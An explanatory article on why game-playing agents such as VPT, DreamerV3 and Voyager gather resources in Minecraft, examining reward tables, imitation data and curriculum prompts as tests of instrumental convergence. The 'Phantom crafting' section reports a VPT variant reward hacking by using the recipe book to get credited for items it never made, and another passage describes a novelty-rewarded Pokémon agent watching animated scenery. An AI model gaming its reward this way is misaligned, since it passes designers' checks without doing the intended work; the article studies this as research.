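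In 2022, OpenAI's VPT became the first agent known to make a diamond pickaxe. It first learned to imitate online videos of people playing, and reinforcement learning then trained it to make the pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. Baker and colleagues chose which items to reward by working backward through the tech tree from the diamond pickaxe. They added the three diamonds and two sticks it requires, then the iron pickaxe for mining the diamonds, and so on. They rounded some quantities up to match what a human player might gather, and added coal and torches because people find them useful.

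| Item | Number that earns a reward | Reward for that number |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1 |
| Sticks | 16 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1 |
| Crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 of each | 1 each |
| Coal | 5 | 2 |
| Torches | 16 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4 |
| Iron ingots | 3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 |
| Diamonds | No limit | 8 for every three |
| Diamond pickaxes | No limit | 8 each |

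Five logs are enough to craft everything on the list, which includes more planks and sticks than a diamond pickaxe alone requires. The team rewarded the agent for collecting eight so that it would have spare wood for fuel or another crafting table. They divided the reward for bulk items by the quantity, because otherwise the agent might have kept making planks and never made the crafting table.

A reward for every step can still mislead an agent. Once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to dig straight down. But this leaves behind the crafting table, which the agent needs to make a stone pickaxe. It is better to pick up the table first, which takes a few seconds and earns no immediate reward.

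Where the agent started made an enormous difference. Chopping a log through the ordinary controls takes about 60 attack actions in a row, so an agent that presses the button half the time at random has about one chance in a billion billion, even if it is already facing a tree. Baker and colleagues compared four setups:

| Starting point | What the agent learned to get |
|---|---|
| Random behavior | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves, but no reliable logs |
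| The general VPT model | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| A version further trained on videos of new games | The whole sequence, including diamond pickaxes |
| The same version, without a penalty for departing from its earlier behavior | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The penalty in the last row deals with forgetting. While the agent is learning to chop trees for reward, it can lose skills that it picked up from videos but hasn't yet had a chance to use, such as making a pickaxe. To prevent this, the team added a term to the training objective:

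$$L = \rho\,\text{KL}(\pi_{pt}, \pi_{\theta})$$

Here π_pt is the original policy, π_θ is the one in training, and the KL divergence measures how far apart their action probabilities are. The penalty is large when the new policy rarely takes actions that the original takes often. Its weight, ρ, started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, which works out to about 0.03 at the end. The agent was therefore penalized throughout training for behaving unlike the people in the videos. Its collecting reflects both the reward table and human habits, and the success rates don't show how much each contributed.

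The full method produced iron pickaxes in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20% and diamond pickaxes in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and ten minutes to play did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. The agent found diamonds more often than the humans but turned them into a pickaxe far less often. This may be because the agent earned a reward for every diamond, whether or not it made anything, while the humans needed diamonds only for the pickaxe. The agent may also have run out of time or lacked the three diamonds the recipe requires.

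### Paid items it ignored and unpaid things it did

The agent's behavior didn't match the reward table exactly. Baker and colleagues note that it rarely collected the additional logs, even though they earned a reward. It also rarely burned coal as fuel or placed its torches, which earned nothing after they were made.

Skipping the extra logs may well have been the right choice. The best agent averaged about 25 points per ten-minute game, so it earned an eighth of a point, the reward for a log, about every three seconds. Breaking a log off a tree also takes about three seconds, plus the walk to the tree. Gathering a sixth log therefore earns points slightly more slowly than continuing with the rest of the game. Goal-directed collecting predicts that an agent will stop early, but an agent that imitates people who gather only a few logs would stop early too.

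Some of the agent's unrewarded actions are more revealing. It returned to crafting tables it had placed earlier, and it burned wooden pickaxes as fuel once it was ready to make iron tools. By then it had already earned the reward for the wooden pickaxe and had a better tool. Burning the pickaxe treats it only as a means to an end, which an agent that valued wooden pickaxes for themselves wouldn't do. But keeping the pickaxe would have earned no further reward, so the agent lost none by burning it. Human players know this trick too, so the agent could have learned it from videos, and reinforcement learning may only have made it more common.

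### Phantom crafting

One version of VPT found a way to earn the reward for an item without making it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems that found unexpected solutions, describes how. Minecraft has a recipe book in which players can click on an item to fill the crafting grid with its ingredients. If the agent clicked on an item and closed the inventory before the grid filled up, the item appeared in its inventory. The game didn't count this as crafting, no ingredients disappeared, and the agent couldn't use the item, but the reward function detected a new item and gave the agent the reward.

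Phantom crafting is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a reward without doing what its designers meant to encourage. It also separates having an item from being able to use it, which normally go together in Minecraft. The agent couldn't use a phantom table to make a pickaxe, but it made phantom tables anyway because the table itself earned a point, which makes this a nearly pure case of requested collecting.

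The agent that started from videos of new games didn't learn the trick. The researchers suggest that it already had a strong tendency to make tables properly, and real tables led to tools, ore and much more reward. Once an agent regularly reaches those later items, making a phantom table forfeits far more reward than the point it earns. If so, the agent came to value a usable table for the later rewards, which is what learning an instrumental goal would look like. But this is a hypothesis, and the stronger habit from imitation could have been enough by itself.

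The two accounts of the affected agent differ on how far it got. According to Dharna and colleagues, training from the general VPT model failed to teach even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, probably mainly because phantom crafting left the agent without a working crafting table. But in the 2022 paper, the agent trained from that model learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, and then got stuck on smelting iron ingots. Regularly mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, which an agent can't make without a working table.

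The 2022 version is more convincing on this point because its measurements fit together. The agent's reward levelled off near 13, and the wood and stone items plus three iron ore add up to 12. The recipe-book trick couldn't have produced the ore, which has no recipe. Jeff Clune is an author of both papers, so the later account is more than hearsay, and it may describe an earlier training run. Or the agent may have made real tables but phantom furnaces. That would explain why it stopped at smelting, which Baker and colleagues attribute to the starting model's tiny chance of smelting an ingot. But this is a guess, and the 2026 account specifically mentions the table.

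### Paying only for the last item

Rewarding only the final item would rule out the possibility that an agent collects resources just because each one earns a reward. If an agent were rewarded only for an iron pickaxe and still learned to chop trees, it would be chopping them to get the pickaxe. Neither DreamerV3 nor VPT provides this evidence, since both relied on rewards along the way.

An agent learns from a reward only after getting it at least once, and random actions won't produce an iron pickaxe. Even if the agent made one by luck, discounting would shrink the reward to almost nothing at the step where it collected its first log. A discount factor closer to 1 would help but make learning less stable, and the agent would still have to make the pickaxe by chance first.

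*MineDojo* reports the first obstacle even on short tasks. In one, the agent starts with an empty bucket near a cow and has to milk the cow. An agent rewarded only for success never learned to do this. The same kind of reward worked about half the time for killing a spider, probably because spiders, unlike cows, come to the player.

Fan, Wang and colleagues got around the problem with a learned reward. They trained a model called MineCLIP on YouTube clips of Minecraft and the words that players spoke in them, so that it could score how well a short video matches a sentence. During training, MineCLIP compares the agent's last 16 frames with the description of its task and with some unrelated descriptions. The reward is

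$$r = \max\left(P - \tfrac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

where P is the probability that MineCLIP gives to the correct description and N is the number of descriptions. The agent therefore earns a reward whenever its view looks more like the task than chance would predict, for example when it walks up to a cow with its bucket. With this signal added to the reward for success, the best version milked the cow in more than half of its attempts, about as well as with a reward that the researchers had designed by hand.

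MineCLIP needs no list of items, so it avoids one kind of requested collecting. But these experiments are weak evidence about whether agents would climb the tech tree, because the designers supplied the bucket, shears or sword. The policies learned to use a tool the agent already held, so the agent had no reason to spend time chopping wood. A MineCLIP reward for a longer task could bring requested collecting back in a less visible form. People who make videos about iron pickaxes spend much of their time chopping trees and digging, so an agent could earn a reward for doing the same.

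Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) came closer to the test we want in *Multi-task Curriculum Learning in a Complex, Visual, Hard-Exploration Domain*. They trained an agent to obtain whichever item they named. A bonus for items that were new in the current game helped it learn, and limiting the bonus to items it couldn't yet obtain reliably helped more. With that limit, an agent that can reliably obtain logs gets no reward for a log unless logs are the goal. It still needs logs to make a furnace, so it gathers them on the way without reward.

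Unlike DreamerV3's setup, this one varies the goal and gives no reward for easy items. Gathering fewer logs when the goal is dirt than when it is a furnace would suggest that the agent's collecting is goal-directed, while gathering equal numbers would suggest habit. Even a clear result would test only a small part of the instrumental convergence thesis, because the goals are all items from the same game.

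### Paying for novelty

Researchers can also reward the agent for finding something new instead of for items, an approach often called curiosity or intrinsic motivation. It seems like a promising way to get an agent to make tools without rewarding it for them directly, because a player with a pickaxe can reach places and things that a player without one can't. If the agent learned to make pickaxes in order to see more of the world, they would be instrumental to a goal that doesn't include any item.

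But agents can often find novelty in easier ways. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Peter Whidden trained on the game Pokémon Red, rewarding it for each screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. It left the first house quickly but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water and flowers and wandering characters kept producing new images. Watching these was easier than travelling to the next town. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference between screens. Minecraft also has moving water, animals and changing light, and walking in one direction keeps revealing new landscape, so an agent rewarded for novelty might never make a pickaxe.

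Testing this in Crafter took little compute. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft that Danijar Hafner, who also developed Dreamer, introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). The player sees a small map from above, gathers wood and stone, makes pickaxes at a table, and has to eat, drink and sleep. There are 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling to mining a diamond. In the standard version, the player gets one point the first time it unlocks each achievement in a game, plus small rewards for gaining health and small penalties for losing it. The relevant version here is the one without any reward from the game.

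Hafner combined the success rates for the achievements into a score:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

where s_i is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocks achievement i, and N is 22. The logarithm means that going from 0% to 1% on a hard achievement counts for more than going from 90% to 95% on an easy one. An agent can't get a high score just by drinking water and collecting saplings. The results after a million steps were:

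| Player | What it tried to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Nothing | 1.6% |
| RND | Find unfamiliar images | 2.0% |
| Plan2Explore | Find situations where its predictions are uncertain | 2.1% |
| DreamerV2 | Earn points for achievements | 10.0% |
| Human experts | Unlock achievements | 50.5% |

The curious agents did barely better than random, while a predecessor of DreamerV3 that earned points for achievements scored five times as high. If tools were an easily discovered way to see more of the world, we would expect the curious agents to have climbed much further up the tech tree. But they had only a million steps, while DreamerV3 had 100 million in Minecraft, and their methods date from before 2021. The result could mean that the agents couldn't find the tools or that they had little use for them.

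Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) later used Crafter to study what drives people. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, they compared adults and children with AI agents playing the game. They measured the variety of situations each player encountered, how much the player learned, and empowerment, which is how much a player's actions control what happens next. Variety and empowerment correlated with human progress in the game, but the measure of learning didn't do so consistently. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising.

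Empowerment resembles the definition of power in the previous section, except that it counts the outcomes a player can bring about regardless of their value. A pickaxe increases empowerment because the player can then choose whether to break a stone. A correlation between empowerment and progress in Crafter therefore doesn't show whether people are seeking control or gain it by making tools for other reasons.

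An agent trained to maximize empowerment would clearly be collecting wood and making pickaxes because they give it more options. But it would be an odd test of instrumental convergence, because having options would be its final goal. The thesis predicts that agents will want options even when their final goal is something else, such as a house or a view of the sea.

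## Agents that imitate human players

OpenAI's VPT could chop down trees before it received any reward, so its early collecting must come from what people do in the videos it imitated and from which videos OpenAI chose.

### Turning videos into key presses

Behavioral cloning requires a record of what players did, but a video from the internet shows only what was on the screen. Baker and colleagues therefore used a second model, an inverse dynamics model, to infer what the player pressed. They paid people to play while software recorded their inputs, and trained the model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. It processes 128 frames at once, or 6.4 seconds, so it can use what happened after an action to identify it. If the inventory opens in the next frame, for example, the player probably pressed E. On recordings not used in training, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.

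The team used this model to label the internet videos with actions. They then trained VPT to predict those actions from the past alone, by minimizing

$$\sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

where the o's are the frames up to time t, a_t is the action on the label, and π_θ is the probability that VPT gives to it. VPT does well if it gives a high probability to whatever the player did next. The formula doesn't mention logs, tools or goals.

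Some of the paid players were told to collect as much wood as possible. Their recordings were used only to train the labeling model, so they helped it recognize chopping but gave VPT no extra examples to imitate.

### How the choice of videos favors collecting

Baker and colleagues searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and "let's play minecraft episode 1", and dropped videos whose titles or descriptions included terms such as multiplayer or time-lapse. This gave them about 270,000 hours of video. They then paid workers to sort 8,800 sample images and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier kept footage of survival mode, which has health and hunger bars at the bottom of the screen, and removed creative mode, other games and clips with logos or faces on top, leaving about 70,000 hours.

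The team filtered the videos mainly to match the conditions of their tests. The filter also meant that the data contained a lot of resource gathering, because it removed nearly all footage of creative mode, where players don't need to gather materials. Many of the search phrases also lead to tutorials, whose makers gather wood partly to show viewers how to do it.

The team also removed moments when players did nothing. People leave the keys and mouse alone about 35% of the time, but early versions of the model often did so more than 95% of the time. Cutting idle frames generally helped and raised every crafting rate. VPT therefore learned from recordings in which people hardly ever seem to stop and look around, which makes all kinds of activity more likely, including collecting.

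### An hour without a goal

Baker and colleagues then put VPT into new survival worlds for 60 minutes at a time, with no reward and no instructions. It chopped trees and turned logs into planks, sticks and occasionally a crafting table. It also picked flowers and made dyes from them, killed zombies, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, and took rare items from village chests.

VPT made little use of its wood, which suggests that it was copying human players rather than gathering resources because they could be useful. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per game, or about one every five hours, while the paid players averaged 5.44 an hour. It got no further up the tech tree than the table. The flowers and dyes also point to copying, since they are mostly decorative and aren't needed to make any pickaxe.

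The low number of tables is weaker evidence of habit than it seems, though. Crafting takes finer control than chopping, and VPT's input shows the crafting menu at only 128 by 128 pixels. An agent that gathered wood to make a table but couldn't work the menu would produce similar numbers. VPT was also trained on relatively little footage of new worlds. The team's search for it found about 3,000 hours, 4% of the total, and someone who has played in the same world for weeks has less need of another table.

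### Training on early games and house-building

To see how the data affects behavior, Baker and colleagues trained VPT further on two narrower datasets. One was those 3,000 hours, taken from the first five minutes of videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "from scratch". The other was about 420 hours of paid players building a basic house. The table shows how much each version collected or made compared with the original VPT.

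| Item | After early-game videos | After house-building play |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |
| New abilities | None | Wooden tools, mining cobblestone, stone tools |

None of these versions had a reward or a goal. The researchers changed how much wood the agent gathered just by changing whom it imitated.

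The house-building result is especially interesting because the task didn't require tools. The players had ten minutes to build a house out of dirt, wood and sand, all of which they could gather by hand, though they were also allowed to use wooden or stone tools. Many of them spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and mining stone for better tools, and only then collected building materials. These players treated tools as an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense, making them to help build the house.

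The model learned to make tools better than it learned to build houses. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, it sometimes built rudimentary shelters, while its toolmaking improved enormously. If the 213-fold increase starts from the 0.19 tables above, the model made about 40 crafting tables an hour, over seven times as many as the paid players and far more than anyone needs to build a house. It seems to have learned that people make crafting tables in new worlds, but not to recognize when they have enough.

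Part of this has more mundane explanations. Players differ less in their first two minutes of play than in the houses they build, so early play is easier to predict. The house-building data also included real key presses instead of inferred ones, which may have helped with the precise actions that crafting requires.

An hour of free play also seems to understate what VPT had learned from the videos. Its results in new worlds stopped improving about a third of the way through training, but later versions still did better than earlier ones after further training on the house-building data. VPT made stone tools only when the team had first trained it on the full 70,000 hours of video.

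### Copying people without their reasons

The people in the videos gather wood because they want a house, a pickaxe or something to burn. A model could copy the gathering without representing any of these purposes. For example, it might learn only that when a tree is nearby and the player's hands are empty, the player walks over and holds down the attack button. This rule would predict the actions of builders, miners and tutorial makers about equally well, and the training objective only measures prediction. In a new world, a model following the rule would go to the nearest tree whether or not wood was useful.

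Imitating human players can give an agent the benefits of their planning. Dharna and colleagues point out that human play takes long-term goals into account. For instance, players take a crafting table with them if they will need it later. A model that picks up its table because people usually do will also have it when it needs to craft another pickaxe, even if nothing in the model represents that future use.

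Imitating human play can require little memory. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained *NitroGen*, a model from NVIDIA and several universities, by behavioral cloning on over 1,000 games and found no benefit from giving it more than one past frame. The model takes a single frame, produces the next 16 actions and repeats, which is enough to get through some fights and platform levels. But the team chose test tasks in which the first frame makes clear what to do. Making a diamond pickaxe isn't such a task, though even a single frame can contain strong hints about a player's goal.

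The main reply is that predicting people well may require modeling what they want. OpenAI makes this point about VPT, describing behavioral cloning as a task that "requires inferring what the person wants to do". Imagine two players who have each just collected three logs. One has been leveling a patch of ground and will probably make planks for a wall. The other has been looking into a cave and will probably make a pickaxe. A model that can tell them apart will make better predictions. In symbols, the probability of the next action a, given everything so far h, is

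$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, g)$$

where g runs over the goals the player might have. The model could work this out by guessing the goal and then asking what someone with that goal would do. It could also reach nearly the same answer through many direct associations, such as "flat ground, then planks". The equation tells us what a perfect predictor's answers would be, but not how it gets them.

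Scale probably helps imitation agents learn why players act as they do. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger models with more data attend more reliably to what caused a player's action. A weak model might keep chopping a tree because the arm on the screen is already swinging. The swing predicts the next frame well, but it isn't the reason players chop.

A model can also predict what a player with a goal will do without having that goal itself, just as a chess commentator can predict White's attack without wanting White to win. VPT chooses each action according to its predicted probabilities, then uses its past actions to predict the next one. Once it has made a pickaxe, its game looks like a miner's, so mining becomes more likely. It could follow a plan for some time this way with no goal beyond prediction. The same process may explain why early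 versions did nothing for so long, because someone who has been standing still will usually stand still for another twentieth of a second.

In explaining why agents collect, whether VPT's collecting responds to goals matters more than whether VPT "really" has them. Its collecting would be goal-directed in the sense used here if it stopped chopping because it inferred that it was playing as a builder who already had enough wood.

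### Telling a copied habit from a modeled goal

Simply giving VPT an iron pickaxe and watching whether it still makes a wooden one wouldn't settle this. People with iron pickaxes rarely make wooden ones, so a model that had only memorized what they do would skip it too. Better tests use situations that the videos don't cover:

- Researchers could prepare pairs of games that reach the same view with the same inventory, after different histories. If one history suggests a builder and the other a miner, a model that infers goals should gather different things next. The combinations would have to be unusual enough that the model couldn't have memorized them.
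- They could change a recipe and show the new one on the screen. If the model kept collecting the old ingredients, the cause could be habit, or the model might not be able to read the recipe.
- They could look inside the network for a signal that predicts what the wood is for, and then alter it. Finding the signal isn't enough, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. If changing the signal from "house" to "pickaxe" changed how much wood the model gathered, that would be much stronger evidence.
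- They could train a new model on videos that stop before anyone uses the wood. If it chopped as many trees as VPT, this would prove that habit alone can produce that much collecting, though not that habit is what drives VPT.

All four would be easier with a model that accepts a goal directly, which the original VPT doesn't.

### Newer models trained on gameplay video

VPT's labeling method has spread beyond games. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) lists successful versions for driving, computer use and robot videos. Newer game-playing models still learn from people but often get the actions in other ways. NitroGen reads them from the controller displays that some players show on screen. P2P learned from recorded inputs, according to a comparison of gaming models in *Cortex* (2026). MIT's Mirror learns the controls by trying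 them, and Pan-1, from the robotics company Pantograph, learns them at the end of its training.

| Model | Human play it learned from | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 hours of Minecraft | A labeling model trained on 1,962 hours of recorded inputs |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of over 1,000 games | Controller displays in the videos |
| P2P | Over 8,300 hours | Recorded inputs |
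| Mirror | 2,946 hours of Minecraft, plus extra training for particular tasks | Its own attempts |
| Pan-1 | About 500,000 hours of Minecraft | About 2,000 hours of recorded inputs |

Mirror is the most useful of the first four agents for finding out why agents collect resources. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two models. A video planner takes the game so far as input and generates the next few frames as an expert might play them. A second model predicts which actions would produce those frames. Its predictions are useless at first, but the agent tries them, records what happens and learns from the results. When the agent gets stuck, say on breaking its first block, the planner keeps proposing the same step until random noise in the actions happens to produce it.

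Mirror got as far as an iron pickaxe without learning from rewards or recorded key presses. A version of Mirror that also learned from recorded actions obtained diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4.

The second model learns only which action turns one frame into the next, whatever the task, so its training gives it no preference for trees. Mirror's route to iron must therefore come mainly from the planner, which learned it from footage of people playing. Ryu and colleagues also trained the planner further for survival mode, so the choice of footage may have favored collecting here as well. Researchers could check this directly by giving the planner the same opening view with different tasks and seeing whether the frames it generates show the player heading for a tree.

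### Pan-1 and goals given as pictures

Pan-1 takes a picture as its goal and tries to reach a situation that looks like the picture. Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, said it was trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, seven times as much as VPT. Pan-1's largest version has 4 billion parameters, and the model doesn't yet understand language.

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) explains how it learns goals from videos that have no labels. For any moment in a video, the training process picks a later frame and treats it as the goal. If a player wandered into a village, the village becomes the goal of the preceding minutes, even if the player had been looking for sheep. The model learns to predict the next frame on the way to the goal. It also learns a value function, roughly

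$$V(s, g) \approx P(\text{goal } g \text{ appears later} \mid \text{current situation } s)$$

A smaller set of recordings with actions then teaches it to play.

Pantograph's example goals include walking to a village, getting out of the snow, adding a wooden floor and extending a cobblestone wall. Some of these require materials and others don't, so researchers could compare how the same model behaves under both kinds of goal, which VPT's design rules out. They would need to choose the goal screenshots carefully, because a screenshot can also show what the player is holding. If a picture of a village shows an axe in the player's hand, getting an axe may become part of the goal.

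Pan-1 learns to predict the next frame and also learns a value function, and the two could have opposite effects on how much it collects. If most people who reached a village had chopped a few trees on the way, a model that predicts the next frame will tend to chop them too. The value function could correct this, since stopping at a tree normally doesn't make the village more likely to appear.

But the value function learns from correlations, which can be misleading. Experienced players may gather wood early and also be better at nearly everything else, so having wood would correlate with success at a wide range of goals, including ones that wood doesn't help with. A model that learned this correlation would collect wood for almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts the same behavior, but because wood is useful for many goals. Researchers could test for this by giving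 the agent logs at the start of a randomly chosen half of its games. If the logs raised its estimated chance of reaching the village but not how often it got there, the estimate would reflect the habits of good players rather than any benefit from the wood.

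## How Voyager and similar language-model agents choose what to collect

An agent that runs on a language model doesn't need rewards or videos to learn that crafting a pickaxe takes wood, because the model's training text already included material about the game. What the agent collects depends on the goal people give it and on how the surrounding software turns that goal into tasks. The best-known example is Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced in *VOYAGER* (2023). It sends text to OpenAI's GPT-4 and runs the programs that GPT-4 writes, without doing any training of its own.

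### Voyager's loop

Voyager repeats the same cycle for as long as it plays:

1. The automatic curriculum, which is GPT-4 with one set of instructions, receives a description of the agent's state and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. It replies with a single next task.
2. The system looks in the skill library, a store of programs that worked before, and retrieves the five whose descriptions best match the task. GPT-4, with different instructions, then writes a JavaScript program that can use them along with Mineflayer's functions.
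3. The program runs in the game. Error messages go back to GPT-4, as do reports such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks".
4. A third set of instructions makes GPT-4 a critic. It reads the agent's new state, decides whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to do differently.
5. If the task is complete, the program enters the skill library. Otherwise GPT-4 revises it. After four failed attempts, the system puts the task on the failed list and asks the curriculum for another.

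Each attempt at a program counts as one prompting iteration. The researchers measured Voyager's speed in these iterations, so their figures are counts of calls to the language model, not minutes of play.

GPT-4's instructions for writing programs tell it to check whether the agent has the required items and to collect any that are missing. Many small decisions about collecting therefore end up in the code. One example program, for mining cobblestone, checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe and makes one only if it finds none. The program is partly goal-directed, since it responds to what the agent already has, but it checks only for a wooden pickaxe, so an agent carrying an iron pickaxe and no wooden one would still make a wooden one.

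Another published program makes planks. If the agent has no log, the program mines one but doesn't check the inventory again, so it never determines which kind of plank to make. The program probably passed the critic because the agent was already carrying a log when it ran.

### What the curriculum prompt asks for

GPT-4 chooses tasks for a player whose ultimate goal is "to discover as many diverse things as possible", to accomplish as many diverse tasks as possible and to "become the best Minecraft player in the world". None of this mentions wood. The rest of the prompt narrows the choice considerably:

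- Each task should be a short phrase in a format such as mining a number of blocks, crafting, smelting or cooking an item, killing a creature, or equipping something.
- Tasks should be new and interesting. The player should "look for rare resources, upgrade my equipment and tools using better materials".
- Tasks shouldn't be too hard yet, and the player may repeat one to gather more resources for a harder one.
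- The player should put on better armor if it has some, and open chests it hasn't looked into.
- The player shouldn't build or dig a shelter, even at night.
- Building, placing, planting and trading tasks are off limits.

The prompt also contains a sample answer in which the inventory is empty, so the player should chop down a tree, and the task is "Obtain a wood log."

Voyager bans building tasks because it works with text alone, so its critic can count the logs in an inventory but can't check whether a wall is standing. The ban still removes most goals that don't end with something in the inventory. A goal such as "Reach the sea" doesn't fit any of the suggested formats either.

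The information the curriculum receives about the agent is slanted in the same direction. At the start of a game, the prompt lists only a "core inventory" of logs, planks, sticks, crafting tables, furnaces, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords and axes. An agent carrying only flowers would appear to have nothing until it had completed seven tasks. Health, hunger and the time of day appear in the prompt only after 15 tasks. Voyager takes an average of 11 iterations to make a stone tool, too few to complete 15 tasks, so the curriculum can't have chosen those first tools in response to hunger or nightfall.

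Much of Voyager's collecting therefore follows from the researchers' instructions. They asked for variety, rare resources and better tools, and the curriculum turned this into tasks for particular items. An iron pickaxe fits the prompt both as a new item and as an upgrade, which would be enough to put it on the task list even if it weren't also needed to mine gold, redstone and diamonds. GPT-4 mainly contributes the order of the tasks, such as getting wood before iron.

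Wang and colleagues compare their approach to novelty search, in which a program looks for behavior unlike anything it has tried. The curiosity-driven agents in Crafter also sought novelty but did barely better than random. Voyager had the advantage of a language model trained on text about which tools lead to new things, and a prompt instructing it to upgrade its tools.

### From empty hands to iron tools

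Wang and colleagues don't print a complete log of a game. This table is a reconstruction of roughly how one begins, made by putting the examples from their prompts and code in order. The last two tasks are inferences from the inventory beside them.

| What the agent has | Next task | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Obtain a wood log | The program finds a tree and collects a log |
| Crafting table, 6 planks, 4 sticks | Craft a wooden pickaxe | The first program makes nothing, and the critic points out that three planks and two sticks will do |
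| Wooden pickaxe | Mine 8 cobblestone | The program explores until it finds stone |
| Stone pickaxe | Mine 5 iron ore | The critic accepts five pieces of raw iron |
| Stone pickaxe, furnace, crafting table, 4 raw iron, 1 coal, 7 planks and some leftovers | Smelt raw iron | The furnace produces ingots |
| Iron ingots and sticks | Craft an iron pickaxe | The agent can now mine diamonds |

Voyager collects more than the recipes need. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, but the sample task is to collect five pieces of iron ore. The critic also accepts any surplus. In one of its examples, an agent with four logs has completed the task of mining three. The sample code for smelting puts one piece of fuel into the furnace for every ingot, although one piece of coal is enough for eight. A model working from that code would calculate that five ingots take five pieces of coal. *Minecraft Gameplay And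 Voyager Seed Skills Research* (2026), a developer's project notes, lists a program called mineFiveCoalOres among Voyager's stored skills, and the fuel ratio in the sample code may be one reason for it.

The researchers also reduced the need to collect. Voyager picks up its crafting table and furnace after each program, and if it dies, it keeps its inventory. Armor is therefore worth less to Voyager than to an ordinary player. Yet in all three main runs, it acquired an iron helmet, chestplate, leggings and boots, which together take 24 ingots, eight times as many as an iron pickaxe. The prompt explains this better than the need to survive does, since each piece of armor is both a new item and an upgrade.

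### How much Voyager found

Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items in its three runs of 160 iterations. Besides tools and armor, these included a lightning rod, a spyglass, a pufferfish and a lily pad. Such items fit Voyager's instruction to discover diverse things better than they fit a direct route to diamonds.

The team compared Voyager with three general methods for getting a language model to act, adapted for Minecraft. ReAct has the model reason before it acts, Reflexion adds criticism of failed attempts, and AutoGPT splits the goal into subgoals. All three received the goal of exploring the world and getting as many items as possible. The table gives the average number of iterations each took to reach a level of tool:

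| Agent | Different items per run | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |
| Voyager without the skill library | Not given | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| AutoGPT | 19 | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Reflexion | 5 | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| ReAct | 3 | Never | Never | Never | Never |

ReAct's results show that an agent can have a use for a resource and still not gather it. Its goal was to get as many items as possible, and wood would have helped enormously, but it collected a log in only one of its three runs. One of the others ended with bamboo, dirt, sand and wheat seeds. The model may have identified the right steps but failed to write working code, or it may never have chosen a first step.

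The paper's claim that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT comes from dividing AutoGPT's average of 92 by Voyager's 6. That multiple deserves little weight, because AutoGPT's average covers only three runs and has a standard deviation of 72. The paper also reports that AutoGPT made iron tools in all three runs, but its list of items for one AutoGPT run contains no tools. Perhaps the two sets of figures come from different runs. Voyager's lead is too large for these problems to put in doubt, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

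### Replacing the parts

The researchers also replaced or removed parts of Voyager to see how many items it would still find. With a random curriculum, which picked each task from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained, the agent found 93% fewer items, about four in total. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to tasks being too hard when the agent attempts them out of order.

This result is evidence about instrumental reasoning as well as difficulty. Most tools and metal items on such a list require wood, and GPT-4's instructions told it to write programs that gather whatever is missing. It could in principle have answered "craft a compass" with a program that started by collecting wood from a tree, but it rarely completed the whole chain within four attempts. It needed a person or another copy of GPT-4 to set collecting a log as a separate task.

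The hand-written curriculum had ten tasks, from mining three logs to mining a diamond. Its quantities, such as 11 cobblestone, match the minimum the recipes require. The agent found fewer items with this curriculum than with the automatic one, and the researchers attribute this to the fixed list's inability to adapt to the agent's situation. But completing the list perfectly takes only about a dozen kinds of item, so the agent had little chance of matching the 63 found with the automatic curriculum. The test supports using GPT-4's curriculum to find a variety of items, but it isn't evidence that the curriculum helps agents reach diamonds.

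Removing the critic cut the item count by 73%, because the critic's check determined whether Voyager retried a task or moved on. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its programs as when the weaker GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 chose the tasks and checked the results in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker model would choose different things to collect.

GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time. These were reasonable guesses, since Minecraft has the same equipment in a series of better and better materials. GPT-4 also tended to use cobblestone, which doesn't burn, as furnace fuel.

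### Giving Voyager a different goal

In a separate test, the team emptied Voyager's inventory, moved it to a new world and assigned it an item. GPT-4 broke the assignment into subgoals, replacing the open-ended curriculum. Voyager could still use the skills it had stored. These are the average iterations it took, with a limit of 50:

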